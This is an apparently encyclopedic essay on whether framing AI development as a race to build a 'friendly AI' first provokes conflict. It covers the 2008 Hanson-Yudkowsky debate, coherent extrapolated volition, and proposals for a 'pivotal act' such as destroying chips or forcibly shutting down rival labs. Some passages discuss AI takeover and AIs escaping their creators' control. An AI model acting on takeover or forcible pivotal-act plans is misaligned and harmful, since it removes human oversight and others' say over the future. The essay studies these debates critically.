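# Whether discussing friendly AI projects is harmful: how framing affects AI development strategy

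## What a friendly AI project is, and how talking about one could do harm

Friendly AI is a very capable artificial intelligence whose goals are reliably good for humanity. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A friendly AI project is a team that aims to build such a system, usually before others build an unsafe one. For more than a decade, many of the people most worried about advanced AI framed the danger this way. Some critics replied that the framing was itself dangerous, because talk of a team that must build AI first could help start a race, and could do damage in other ways even without one.

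### Why there had to be a project, and why it had to come first

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined friendly AI as the production of helpful and harmless actions in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He expected such systems to improve themselves far past the human level, perhaps very quickly, so he ruled out safeguards that depended on the AI being dim or misinformed and argued that it would have to want the right things. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory, states, "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

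The case for going first rested on a belief that nobody could stop AI. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun, had argued in 2000 that "we" should give up the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" existed. Most governments might ban AI, but computing power would keep getting cheaper, putting AI within reach of the countries that ignored the ban, then of factions, and eventually of a lone hacker, so a ban would change who built it. He also thought delay would be harmful because more computing power makes it easier to build AI but not to make it friendly, which depends on understanding. And he thought a friendly AI would help people handle nanotechnology safely more than safe nanotechnology would help with AI.

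Yudkowsky thought a careful team would be at only a small disadvantage against a careless one, because friendliness would take at most a tenth of the programming hours needed for the rest of the AI. The exception was a great surplus of computing power, which would make crude methods such as directed evolution work as well as design. Friendliness would then take most of the work, and any project that "cheated" would finish ahead. Humanity might survive ten leading projects in that case, he wrote, "but not a hundred". A team that wanted to slow its own AI's ascent for safety could also do so only briefly, and more briefly the shorter its lead. In the founding document, then, a race already limits how careful anyone can be, although the rivals are careless researchers rather than enemies.

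Who should do the building stayed unsettled for years. In a 2013 discussion, which Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* transcribes, Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem on its own, so the mission was "just go do it". He had little hope of giving a finished safety method to some other team on the point of switching on a dangerous machine, because he thought safety had to go into the design from the ground up. It need not happen in MIRI's basement, he added, but it would take a project far more worried than any he could see. In the LessWrong thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* he gave another reason for aiming to build: people who see their job as lecturing others are unlikely to confront the hardest parts of the problem. (LessWrong is the web forum where much of this debate took place.)

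Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, was less sure. His essay *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (MIRI, 2013) records a compromise he and Yudkowsky reached over the organisation's bylaws. MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", build a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane goals, though Muehlhauser hoped that building one would never be necessary.

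### A term that would not hold still

Bill Hibbard, an early critic at the University of Wisconsin, saw a political problem in the loose wording. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) pointed out that on Yudkowsky's definition, only an AI that was already superintelligent (far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) could work out what friendliness required. Until then, "programmers" would decide, and Hibbard expected their employers, rich companies and governments, to define friendliness in terms of profit and power. He wanted a strong public movement to push government into regulating AI, whereas Yudkowsky had predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be unworkable.

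In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) then revised the goal of a friendly AI, proposing that it act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. He opened with a warning that his own terminology was misleading. By 2012, people inside the community were complaining about the term too. ChrisHallquist (2012), in *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, noted that some writers restricted it to designs with an explicit mathematical goal, and that it was hard to see why they excluded certain AIs that looked safe under the official definition. In a comment, Kaj Sotala collected passages from a decade of usage, some of which used the term for any safe and beneficial AI and others for one particular design of Yudkowsky's. Another commenter, PhilGoetz, thought the term was deliberately vague, to win people's agreement before they knew what they were agreeing to. That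 is uncharitable, and a reply fairly pointed out that nobody can fully specify a procedure that nobody has yet invented. Still, "friendly" implies approval, so a team that applies it to its own project in effect suggests that other projects are less friendly.

### Who builds, and who rules afterwards

People easily confuse several terms about power in this debate. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A singleton can be good, bad or neutral. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine would qualify, and so could a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself.

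A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. It is one way a singleton could form, since Bostrom notes that whoever held such a lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up. A singleton could also form without any one party winning, if nations slowly agreed on common institutions.

The other pair of terms describes who builds the AI. In centralised development, one project, company, state or international body builds the most advanced AI. In distributed development, many independent actors build it and none dominates. Neither approach determines who rules afterwards. In 2001, Yudkowsky imagined several competing teams and opposed any review board over them, yet he expected the successful AI to become something like a single operating system for the solar system. Conversely, an international consortium could build the AI in one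 place and leave the world's many governments as they were.

### Four ways the talk might do harm

A framing is a way of describing facts that makes some actions look natural and others strange, when another description of the same facts would not. For example, in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) looked back on a plan he had argued against since 2004. He first described it as building a friendly AI "to take over the world" in order to reduce risk, but changed this to building a "world-altering" one after two readers discussed it with him. The disagreement was partly over what MIRI had intended. One commenter, who had spent years among its researchers, remembered a programme of technical work, field-building and improving the judgement of decision-makers. But the disagreement was plainly also about wording, since people who resist a plan to take over the world might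 fund a plan to alter it.

Critics of the friendly AI framing make at least four separate claims about harm, and often run them together.

**It makes rivals race or strike.** If a team or a government announces that whoever builds first will settle everyone's future, those who believe it have reason to hurry, or to attack before the leader finishes. The economist Robin Hanson raised a version of this objection with Yudkowsky in 2008. James Miller imagined an extreme case in his book *Singularity Rising*, which he quoted in the comments to the LessWrong post *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. In it, an American president believes that China is about to switch on an AI with a 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. He orders a strike with a thousand hydrogen bombs, reasoning that it will buy a decade of unhurried work, that the work will yield a friendly AI, and that trillions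 of future lives outweigh a billion deaths now. The scenario is fiction and isn't evidence that any leader would think this way, but it shows how someone could use the friendly AI premise to justify mass killing if they treated its payoff as near-certain and vast.

**It draws new builders into the field.** Wei Dai says MIRI's plan "predictably inspired others", including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join. A commenter on his post objects that he has merged two things Yudkowsky did: trying to build a friendly AI, and telling the world that superintelligence was coming and mattered enormously. The commenter doubts that anyone founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, which looked from outside like a safety group with no prospect of building anything, but thinks there is a decent case that the publicity sped AI up. The two activities can be pursued separately, since *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a strategy series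 on LessWrong, lists forming a friendly AI team as one option alongside raising awareness. If the warnings about superintelligence were what drew people in, dropping the talk of a project would not have prevented it.

**It makes a safety-minded group behave badly.** A team that believes it must win will value speed and secrecy, and Wei Dai argues that both undermine its grounds for trusting its own work. Cryptographers have published security proofs for the whole research community to attack, only to find years later that a hidden assumption was wrong. A small closed team would not have that outside check. If it were suitably cautious, it would never launch its AI, which makes the plan pointless, and if it did launch, it would be reckless. He adds that people tend to think of themselves as careful and of others as reckless, so almost any group can conclude that "we should build it only because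 someone worse will". Another commenter counters that MIRI, after some years of confidential research, judged that its approach was failing and changed course, as a responsible team should. But that is only one case, and MIRI was never close enough to success to give up much by stopping.

**It makes central control look like the only answer.** Once the question is which project should win, people stop considering proposals in which no single project wins. In a 2011 paper in Sotala's collection, Mark Waser accused friendly AI of putting all of humanity's eggs into one untested basket and of dividing the universe into us and them. Wei Dai believes the plan also made it hard for people calling for a pause to win attention and resources. A reader of the same post asked for examples, which was reasonable because it is difficult to document the absence of a conversation.

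These claims can be true or false independently, and the remedies for the harms they describe conflict. A team that keeps quiet to avoid alarming its rivals also gives up the outside scrutiny that might keep it honest.

### Reasons to talk anyway

The simplest reason for publicity is that people whose lives are at risk should hear about the danger. The commenter who thought publicity might have sped up AI was still inclined to favour it, for roughly this reason.

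Research also needs people who can do the mathematics, and in 2013 MIRI was running workshops to gather them. Muehlhauser's essay says this was urgent because he feared that the world's elites would not take the problem seriously until AI was only a few decades away, when it would be especially hard to finish the theory in time. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that wider academic awareness would matter more if many projects were tied for the lead, because then more than one team would need to understand the problem.

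Cooperation also takes time. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* calls for work on treaties, trade and verification. Verification is a weak point of nuclear arms control, and it would be weaker still for software that a few programmers could write in secret. This work can't start until governments know why they would want it. Yet the post also asks whether anyone should publicise the idea of an AI arms race, since governments that took it seriously might begin one sooner. Its author consulted two people privately before posting and concluded that sharing it, at least on LessWrong, would do more good than harm. One reader was appalled that the question had been raised in public at all. Another remarked that nobody can warn about AI's dangers without also bragging about its power.

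A group can warn about the dangers of AI without proposing to build a friendly one, as MIRI now more or less does. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* describes its recent output as the work of a technical governance team and a book for the public. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, on the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, rejects the idea that good people should win the race, arguing that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Calls to stop have also drawn the objection that they could do harm. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises the blogger Scott Alexander's version, in which criticism discourages the most careful developers and leaves the field to reckless ones.

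### What would count as evidence

Showing that the framing provokes rivals requires evidence that actors moved faster or more aggressively than they would have if they had known the same things about the technology but heard it described differently. A government memo that cites a competitor's declared ambition to win would help. A mathematical model would not be enough, since it can show what follows from hostile beliefs but not where those beliefs came from. A founder's account of being persuaded is relevant to whether the framing creates new builders, but it must be paired with an argument that nobody else would have started a similar company a year or two later. Bad conduct by a safety-minded group counts as evidence only if it follows from the belief in a race and not from ordinary commercial pressure, which also makes companies secretive. The claim about central control is the easiest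 to test, because researchers can give people the same facts in different words and see whether support for a single project rises and whether people think of fewer alternatives.

In real history, progress in AI gives people both more to say about winning and more reason to compete, so race talk and competition will rise together even if neither causes the other. Competition also produces race talk, as companies and ministries justify what they are already doing. And talk about AI conveys information as well as a framing. The philosopher David Chalmers, in a passage that *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes, recalled discussing a possible intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent it, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. In his account, they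 thought of AI as a contest without anyone having to describe it as one between friendly and unfriendly projects. One can read this as proof that the framing makes no difference, or as proof that merely raising the subject is enough to do the harm.

Experiments can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the technology, because they keep the technology the same and change only the words. But their participants don't run laboratories or armies. Company and government records cover the people who do, but each decision was made only once, so we can't compare it with the same decision made under different wording.

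## The 2008 exchange between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about provocation on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared. The argument was part of a longer dispute about whether an AI could "foom", their word for improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with their own comments, which contain much of the substance.

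Hanson and Yudkowsky had already misunderstood each other over the word "friendly" two weeks earlier. Hanson had listed factors that affect how far the leading competitor gets ahead. Leaked information and shared standards narrow the gap, for instance, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices widens it. He called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor dominate. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word only for an AI's goals and behavior, so an AI far stronger than everyone else could still be friendly if it didn't kill people or order them about. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence, but the confusion between unequal power and bad goals recurred.

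### How a belief could start a war

Hanson was responding to a story of 27 November 2008 in which Yudkowsky imagined several states racing to produce "uploads" or "ems", working copies of human minds running on computers. One state is a day ahead. If its uploads think ten thousand times faster than people, they can do about a year of research in an hour. They might use that year to speed themselves up tenfold, which would give them ten years of research in the next hour. The leading state could publish its methods, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was holding back a better one. Yudkowsky added that he thought this future was a wrong turn. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, argued that any American or Chinese president who understood such a situation would nationalise the company involved, and that whoever controlled enough obedient ems could use them to create a global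 singleton.

Hanson replied on 29 November with *Total Tech Wars*. He wrote that anyone can describe a new technology as a conflict, because every new technology benefits some people more than others and leaves a few worse off. Anyone can also describe a conflict as a total war. People who believe that the other side wants complete victory, that they can't surrender, and that its every gain is their loss may conclude that they must never cooperate with it or tolerate much dissent or luxury at home. In a total tech war, people apply this reasoning to a technology and conclude that their side must develop it first and share nothing. Describing a conflict this way can make it a total war, because "a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". Such a war can exist without any fighting, since a side may do best to grow quietly and turn its wealth into weapons only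 at the end.

"Exactly when" is too strong, since people can believe they are in a war without anyone else noticing or caring. But elsewhere in the post Hanson describes a more modest and more believable mechanism. If you have enough reason to think that powerful people see a technology as total war, you may have to treat it that way yourself. Talk matters because people use it to guess what others intend.

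Hanson advised against taking other people's discussion of total war as strong evidence that they will wage one, and against discussing a technology in ways that others could reasonably take as strong evidence that we will. When Yudkowsky asked whether certain truths about AI were now forbidden, Hanson answered, "I am not suggesting forbidding speaking of anything". He would presumably accept a sober forecast that ems could give someone an enormous lead, but not a call to get them before the enemy does. Outsiders can't always tell the two apart, because someone who forecasts that a lead will be decisive also has an obvious reason to want it.

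Hanson thought the case for war was weak on the facts as well. Ems were the largest disruption he could foresee, but how abrupt it would be depended on which part of the technology came last. If brain scanning and cell modelling worked well before computers became cheap, ems would replace human workers gradually as computing costs fell. If the last modelling breakthrough came when computers already cost far less than human wages, one group could suddenly become very rich. Even then he saw no special connection with war. Some people could gain a lot from the change, but that is true of every major technology, so anyone who thought this one was different had to explain why. He also expected people to be too inclined to see wars. Governments had wasted money on many projects to win technological races, and overestimated both the benefit of being first and the harm of letting someone else dominate.

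### Smooth, steep, or full of cliffs

Yudkowsky was annoyed by the phrase "total tech war". He said he called such scenarios "winner take all" and would never have used such a combative phrase, which might itself spark violence. He challenged Hanson to find anything so inflammatory in his writings. The complaint has some force, since Hanson was worried about careless talk but had just introduced the word "war" into a discussion of brain scanning. But Hanson had named the frame to argue against it, and he didn't think a milder name would help. He replied that if everything is at stake, winner-take-all is total war, and it hardly matters whether the winner shoots you or starves you.

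The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to leave some party with the option of becoming a singleton. The definition leaves open whether that party takes the option and whether it then hurts anyone, so the term describes the technology, "which is not a moral stance". He thought an AI indifferent to people would take over the universe if the payoff was 1,000 for doing so and 10 for trading, while a benevolent AI might never meddle in anybody's life.

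The distinction is sound, but it wouldn't reassure a rival much. A rival needs to know what the winner intends before losing all power to resist, and Yudkowsky deliberately left that unspecified in his definition.

Yudkowsky's more interesting reply, in a comment on Hanson's post, distinguished three cases. If the technological landscape is smooth, nobody gets far enough ahead to dominate, even if the participants share nothing. If it is steep, the outcome depends on sharing. A participant that hoards its improvements can build on them until it dominates, but when everyone shares, the leader accounts for only a small part of the progress and can't get far ahead. If the landscape has cliffs, everyone may share everything up to some date, and whoever makes the next discovery can still take over the world. Or one participant might leave the agreement and keep reading the others' results while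 adding private discoveries.

Yudkowsky claimed that self-fulfilling prophecies are possible only in the steep landscape, where people who expect others to hoard will hoard too and bring about the dominance they feared. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged there and that AI belonged among the cliffs. He argued that single insights would matter more in AI, so the gaps between projects would be larger. The projects also used such different designs that one AI could make little use of what another had learned.

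Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had in other industries. He pictured a large community of developers improving AI mainly by accumulating knowledge in shared formats, and in that world it is hard to see how one project could get far ahead. James Miller, another guest contributor, suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky might not disagree, because Hanson was talking about the period after the first ems and Yudkowsky about a later intelligence explosion, and a long time might separate the two.

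### What beliefs can still change

Yudkowsky's claim holds up if it is about who gets the option to dominate, because whether a decisive lead is possible depends on whether the landscape is smooth or has cliffs, regardless of what people believe. Hanson, however, was writing about hostility, which can arise in any landscape. The wasteful government projects he complained about were races for technologies that gave nobody mastery of the world, but the belief that they would was enough to cause the races.

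Cliffs make it likely that someone will eventually be able to take over. They don't determine when that happens, how carefully the leader has worked by then, or whether the rivals have signed a treaty or bombed each other in the meantime. Yudkowsky effectively conceded most of this. He said that binding agreements, perhaps enforced by inspecting source code or by constant monitoring, might avert the danger. He also pressed Hanson on what he would do if winner-take-all were true. Hanson said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight to win. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was giving up far too early, and that the sensible response would be to ask how to avoid a total war in those conditions. That question makes sense only if people's choices still matter after the cliffs are known to exist.

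Two days before he listed the three cases, Yudkowsky had gone further, doubting that society could survive even a sufficiently plausible prospect of advanced nanotechnology. He asked what would happen to nuclear deterrence if American intelligence expected Russia to have it within a year and Russian intelligence expected the same of the United States. The danger in this example comes entirely from forecasts, before anyone has built anything. Yudkowsky placed nanotechnology in the steep landscape, so the example doesn't strictly contradict his claim about cliffs. But the danger doesn't depend on whether sharing would work, and a year's warning of a cliff would surely be more frightening.

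Later writers have explained how people's beliefs affect how much care they take. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that one side's racing makes its opponent more likely to race, and that racers give up some safety for speed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Both papers make arguments about what leaders might do, but in the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind did choose unsafe development more often.

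If Yudkowsky was right about AI, these effects matter more than Hanson supposed. Cliffs make the race framing more accurate, but they also make it more dangerous, because a careless winner could kill everyone. In a smooth landscape, a careless race wastes money and perhaps causes accidents from which people recover.

A reader of Hanson's original post raised a better objection to the self-fulfilling argument. The reader pointed out that you can end up in a total tech war because you believe others see it that way, or because you have studied your own payoffs and found that fighting is best whatever anyone else believes. A leader with a brief and overwhelming advantage might well reach the second conclusion alone, and it would then make little sense to blame a blog post. But the leader would need to know whether AI progress will be abrupt or smooth to calculate those payoffs, and Hanson and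 Yudkowsky couldn't agree on that after weeks of argument. Governments would also have to act on estimates, which come partly from public discussion. Talk of abrupt progress could send them into a pointless race if progress is in fact smooth. Hanson's reassurance, if wrong, could leave them without a treaty when they needed one. Neither man tried to work out which mistake would be worse, and the advice about how to talk about AI depends heavily on the answer.

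### Announcing a takeover

The argument became personal in the comments on "Singletons Rule OK". Hanson wrote that telling the world you are building an AI and plan for it to take over "sounds to me like a declaration of total war". He allowed that Yudkowsky might seek the largest possible coalition, design the AI not to favour its makers, and reasonably feel that other projects had forced him to act, but said the plan still sounded like war.

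Yudkowsky applied Hanson's definition of total war to himself. He didn't believe the world was committed to total victory over him. He cooperated with it every time he shopped at a supermarket, and he favoured both dissent and luxury. He also argued that someone fighting a total war should at some point use violence, whereas he was writing a computer program.

Yudkowsky is right about the definition of total war, which describes a state of mind he plainly did not have. Hanson replied that he wasn't very interested in which words fitted best, and asked how things would look to the other side. He argued that a man who steps on an ant isn't waging total war on it, though an ant that understood might think he was. If the man reveals his intention and has badly underestimated the ant, he is in trouble. Hanson concluded that in a world where new AIs can't easily take over, projects that say they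 plan a takeover "could induce serious and harmful conflict".

This version of the objection applies even if the builders aren't aggressive, and it gets stronger the more they overrate their own technology. But it requires an audience that finds the plan credible enough to be worth stopping, even though the plan would in fact fail. Hanson added this condition a week later, when he wrote that such a plan would look like an act of war to "most who thought you could succeed". In 2008, few people thought Yudkowsky could succeed, and Hanson remarked that most AI researchers disagreed with him. The same announcement would be more credible from a government or from the company with the best AI. Even a small chance of success would be reason enough for listeners to stop the project if they stood to lose everything and could stop it easily.

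The speed of the AI's rise also matters. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a post of 11 December, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still work if the rise took two years rather than a week. Hanson commented that if others could see the AI after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". He may be right, but a hidden project can't reassure anyone, and he was relying on reassurance elsewhere in the debate.

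If Hanson is right, the ant argument also counts against having a takeover plan at least as much as against describing it. That is a problem for anyone who wants to change the language but keep the plan. The intention alarms people, and an announcement only reveals it. A team that keeps its plan quiet postpones the alarm, and a rival who discovers a concealed plan is unlikely to react any better than one who was told.

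Hanson was open to the plan under some assumptions, however. In "Stuck In Throat", also of 30 November, he summarised Yudkowsky's position and accepted its last step, that trying to be first with a friendly AI is the only reasonable strategy if a self-improving AI will be impossible to contain and nobody can prevent all the other attempts. He told Yudkowsky that he might well join the coalition on those assumptions. But he couldn't accept that an AI's capability would double in perhaps an hour, faster than any competitor could react. He also wondered whether an AI's makers could slow its growth near the human level and examine its goals.

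By 15 December, Hanson was imagining a dozen people around a ring that makes its first wearer all-powerful. He would grab it himself if they couldn't strike a deal, someone else was about to grab it, and he thought he would use it better. He accepted that the others might kill him on the way. He now approved of someone working on plans for such a case. His remaining objection was that if enough people overestimated its likelihood, they would neglect other futures that deserved attention, a much milder charge than provoking a war. Most of the quarrel over how to talk about an AI takeover had become a disagreement about how quickly one could happen.

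### Friendly projects and friendly products

On 5 December Hanson tried to identify what the worry was. He began with the board game *Imperial*, in which the players are bankers who lend to the great powers of the First World War. If another nation threatens yours, you can fight it or buy control of it. He thought rivals in modern economies could mute conflicts in the same way, by buying shares in each other.

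Hanson then distinguished two kinds of friendliness. Project friendliness is about whether the race will make winners and losers, and how the winners will treat the losers. Projects can improve it by merging, sharing information or owning parts of each other, and the main cause of failure is ordinary distrust. Product friendliness is about whether the AI will cooperate with its creators or rebel against them. Hanson thought developers have strong reasons to get this right, but that a very destructive AI could do far more harm to outsiders than its makers would ever pay for, which might justify regulation. The most likely cause of failure here is poor judgement by people who think they have their creation under control.

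Asked which of these was his main concern, Yudkowsky replied, "The second one, he said without the tiniest trace of hesitation." He argued that an AI might modify itself a billion times, and its goals would have to stay intact through every change. Those goals would also have to be exactly right, because one missing value could turn a utopia into a dystopia. He thought solving this would take new mathematics, and that without it everyone would lose, no matter who was ahead. On these assumptions his choice makes sense, because even a winner who wanted to share the benefits couldn't do so if the AI ignored its instructions.

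Hanson's category doesn't quite fit what Yudkowsky wanted. An AI that faithfully served a dictator would count as product-friendly under Hanson's definition, but Yudkowsky would have been appalled. Focusing on the product also doesn't solve the project problem. Rivals who fear how a winner will treat them have a reason to hurry, and teams that hurry are more likely to build an AI they can't control.

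Hanson thought persuasion was the answer. He said that if every project agreed that the problem was serious, they would isolate their AIs, test them and slow down, so the danger came from the most overconfident leaders. Yudkowsky said that testing wouldn't settle the matter, because an AI would be tested under different conditions from those it would later act in. He agreed that publicising the dangers could help up to a point. Hanson still asked why it wasn't enough to convince most other people, who would then work on the problem and avoid causing it until they had a solution. He said that avoiding standard academic credentials was about the worst way to convince a wide audience.

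Two days later Hanson wrote that if most AI researchers agreed with Yudkowsky, governments would probably regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons. This seems inconsistent with his earlier warning, since here alarm about AI leads to restraint. The explanation may be that Yudkowsky was spreading two beliefs. The belief that whoever builds a friendly AI first decides the future gives rivals a reason to race. But they also have a reason to stop together if they believe that almost anyone who builds a superintelligence will lose control of it. An audience can easily absorb the first belief and ignore the second.

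### An ideal that rivals could share

Yudkowsky thought Hanson had overlooked his answer to the problem of how winners treat losers. He said he had gone to "tremendous lengths" to defuse both the reality and the appearance of conflict between altruistic people over which AI to build. Two projects have something to fight about if one wants a libertarian AI and the other a social-democratic one, but it matters much less who finishes first if both intend their AI to follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition rather than their own politics. Yudkowsky had written in the 2004 paper that the programmers did not deserve a larger vote than anybody else. He meant the procedure as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace or shut down.

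Yudkowsky later explained in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* why rivals might agree to this in advance. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron would each object to an AI with the other's figure built in, but both could accept one that works out the answer from evidence. Agreement is also easier while nobody knows the result. Alice can't easily persuade Carol to back her wishes over Bob's when Carol could have her own wishes counted too. Minorities would also have less reason to seize control. For example, few people would gain much from cruelty to animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group that cared strongly about preventing it should get its way.

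Hanson was unconvinced that outsiders would see it this way. He commented that wanting an AI to follow a very abstract and inclusive procedure is still wanting something, and that many people would regard an attempt to impose it as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that a person who divides a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as one who takes it all. He is right about the ethics, but his reply is incomplete as a prediction about conflict, because people may reject a fair division if they never authorised the person making it.

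The offer was also limited from the start to competent and altruistic projects. Yudkowsky called the rest "meddling dabblers" who would destroy the world, which was unlikely to reassure them. The kind of president Shulman had described, who would nationalise a company to keep its ems out of foreign hands, might not qualify either. Outsiders would have to believe that a project intended to use the procedure and knew how, which is hard to show while keeping the work secret for two years.

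Rivals who share the ideal could fight over the details of the procedure too, and they have a strong reason to care who writes them. In a note he added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's criticism of one way to combine people's wishes, in which they bargain from the starting point of a lottery that makes one person dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99 per cent, the lottery is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would accept almost any deal to avoid it, so the 1 per cent could demand the whole future in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the lottery as a starting point.

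Yudkowsky himself set the most serious limit. In his later account, coherent extrapolated volition is too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a smarter-than-human machine. If such machines were twenty years away or less, he thought it wiser for the first one to carry out a fairly simple pivotal act and to leave humanity's extrapolated wishes to a later system. A pivotal act is a single action by one actor that permanently changes the danger from AI. Rivals could therefore agree entirely about the later system and still have good reason to fear the first.

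## Whether planning to build first and stop everyone else defeats itself

A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* recalls that around 2016 MIRI's researchers deliberately switched from designing an AI that would optimise the world to designing a limited one that would carry out a pivotal act. The act people discussed most was stopping all other AI projects. In 2008 Hanson had to explain why a takeover plan might sound like a declaration of war. It is easier to see why a plan to shut down competitors by force might sound like one.

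### Harm before the act

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley and formerly at MIRI, argued in 2022 that planning to build AGI first and stop everyone else does damage long before anyone can carry out the plan. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first laboratory to build a safe AGI should use it to forcibly shut down all the others. He counted a shutdown as forcible if it violated, or threatened to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication, even if nobody was hurt.

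A laboratory with this plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch expected these people to distrust neighbouring institutions, which would then stop cooperating. The distrust would also spread inside the laboratory. As the laboratory grows, its members know each other less well, and some leave for other employers. A new recruit who voices an ordinary outside opinion starts to look like someone who might betray the plan. Critch (2022) argued in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a chief executive who hires people willing to override property law and state borders for the greater good has to wonder whether one of them will steal a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

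If the laboratory obtains a powerful system, its staff will have waited years to make a difference, and they will know that competitors may soon be able to defend themselves. Critch thought this would make them act rashly, perhaps with an AI whose goals had unnoticed flaws. Departing employees would also have told other laboratories about the plan. People at those laboratories would fear losing any say over the future, and might fear being hurt if a raid on their equipment went wrong. He expected this fear to make them hurry and take more risks.

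This argument relies entirely on reasoning about how organisations tend to behave. Critch gave no example of a laboratory that had sped up because a rival planned a pivotal act, and he noted with relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold that philosophy. Since those companies were competing anyway, the plan can't be necessary for a race. One reader doubted that the plan would even add much, because laboratories already had more than enough reasons to hurry. The plan may not affect whether they race, but a company that expects a competitor to attack it could well behave worse than one that expects to lose customers.

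Critch also worried about how people talked. Some had told him that a laboratory should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI, but when he pressed them, they said that of course they didn't mean it. He thought these half-jokes could terrify outsiders who had no way of knowing they weren't serious, and he wrote partly to discourage such talk.

### A pivot by many hands

Critch accepted much of the reasoning behind the plan, including that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if other projects continue after the first safe AGI arrives, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But it doesn't follow that the first laboratory to build AGI must stop the others itself. Before it has AGI, it will probably have weaker systems that can do surprising things, and it can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate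 the technology. Critch thought humanity should develop ways to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but he objected to AI laboratories planning this themselves.

Critch's follow-up post therefore separated the result from how it is achieved. A pivotal outcome is a large change that puts humanity on a safer path, and a pivotal process is a series of steps by many people and institutions that produces one. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices physically disables any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built and installed parts of it in their own jurisdictions. Critch thought the process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once. He also thought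 it would be easier, since nobody would have to hire people who think like villains or keep alarming everyone else. He did not predict that humanity would manage the coordination, and he set aside whether an immune system would be enough.

Yudkowsky replied that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. His own stock example of a pivotal act was destroying all the advanced chips, which he said he chose to be frank about how drastic any sufficient measure would be. Another commenter, with a career in hardware and software systems, asked what would happen if the network was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia. A false alarm could then lead to an attack on another country.

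These are good objections to the immune system, but they don't show that who acts is irrelevant. States that negotiate a coercive measure can amend it, inspect it and refuse to take part. If a laboratory acts alone, its rivals can do none of this. States that refuse, though, are in much the same position as those rivals. A pivotal process reduces the number of people with reason to be afraid, but by how much depends on how many take part willingly.

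### Would governments be any easier?

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, asked why governments would respond helpfully to demonstrations of dangerous AI when they had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities such as spreading more easily. Governments had already seen plenty of regulatory proposals and alarming results. He thought a ban there should be much easier to achieve, because people understand why plagues are frightening and no huge industry depends on the work. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first. Critch answered that he might bet on Yudkowsky's side if he were watching from outside the universe, but he didn't think giving up on mainstream institutions was productive.

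Other readers doubted the analogy. A pandemic kills individuals but leaves governments in place, while an AI that could overthrow a government threatens the state. One pointed out that the United States had already taken the costly step of denying advanced AI chips to China, and that nothing comparable had happened in biology. The export controls show that a government will act forcefully on AI against a rival, but Critch needs rivals to act together. About a year after his first comment, Wentworth said he should probably lose a little credit for it, since governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development, although he still didn't expect a ban.

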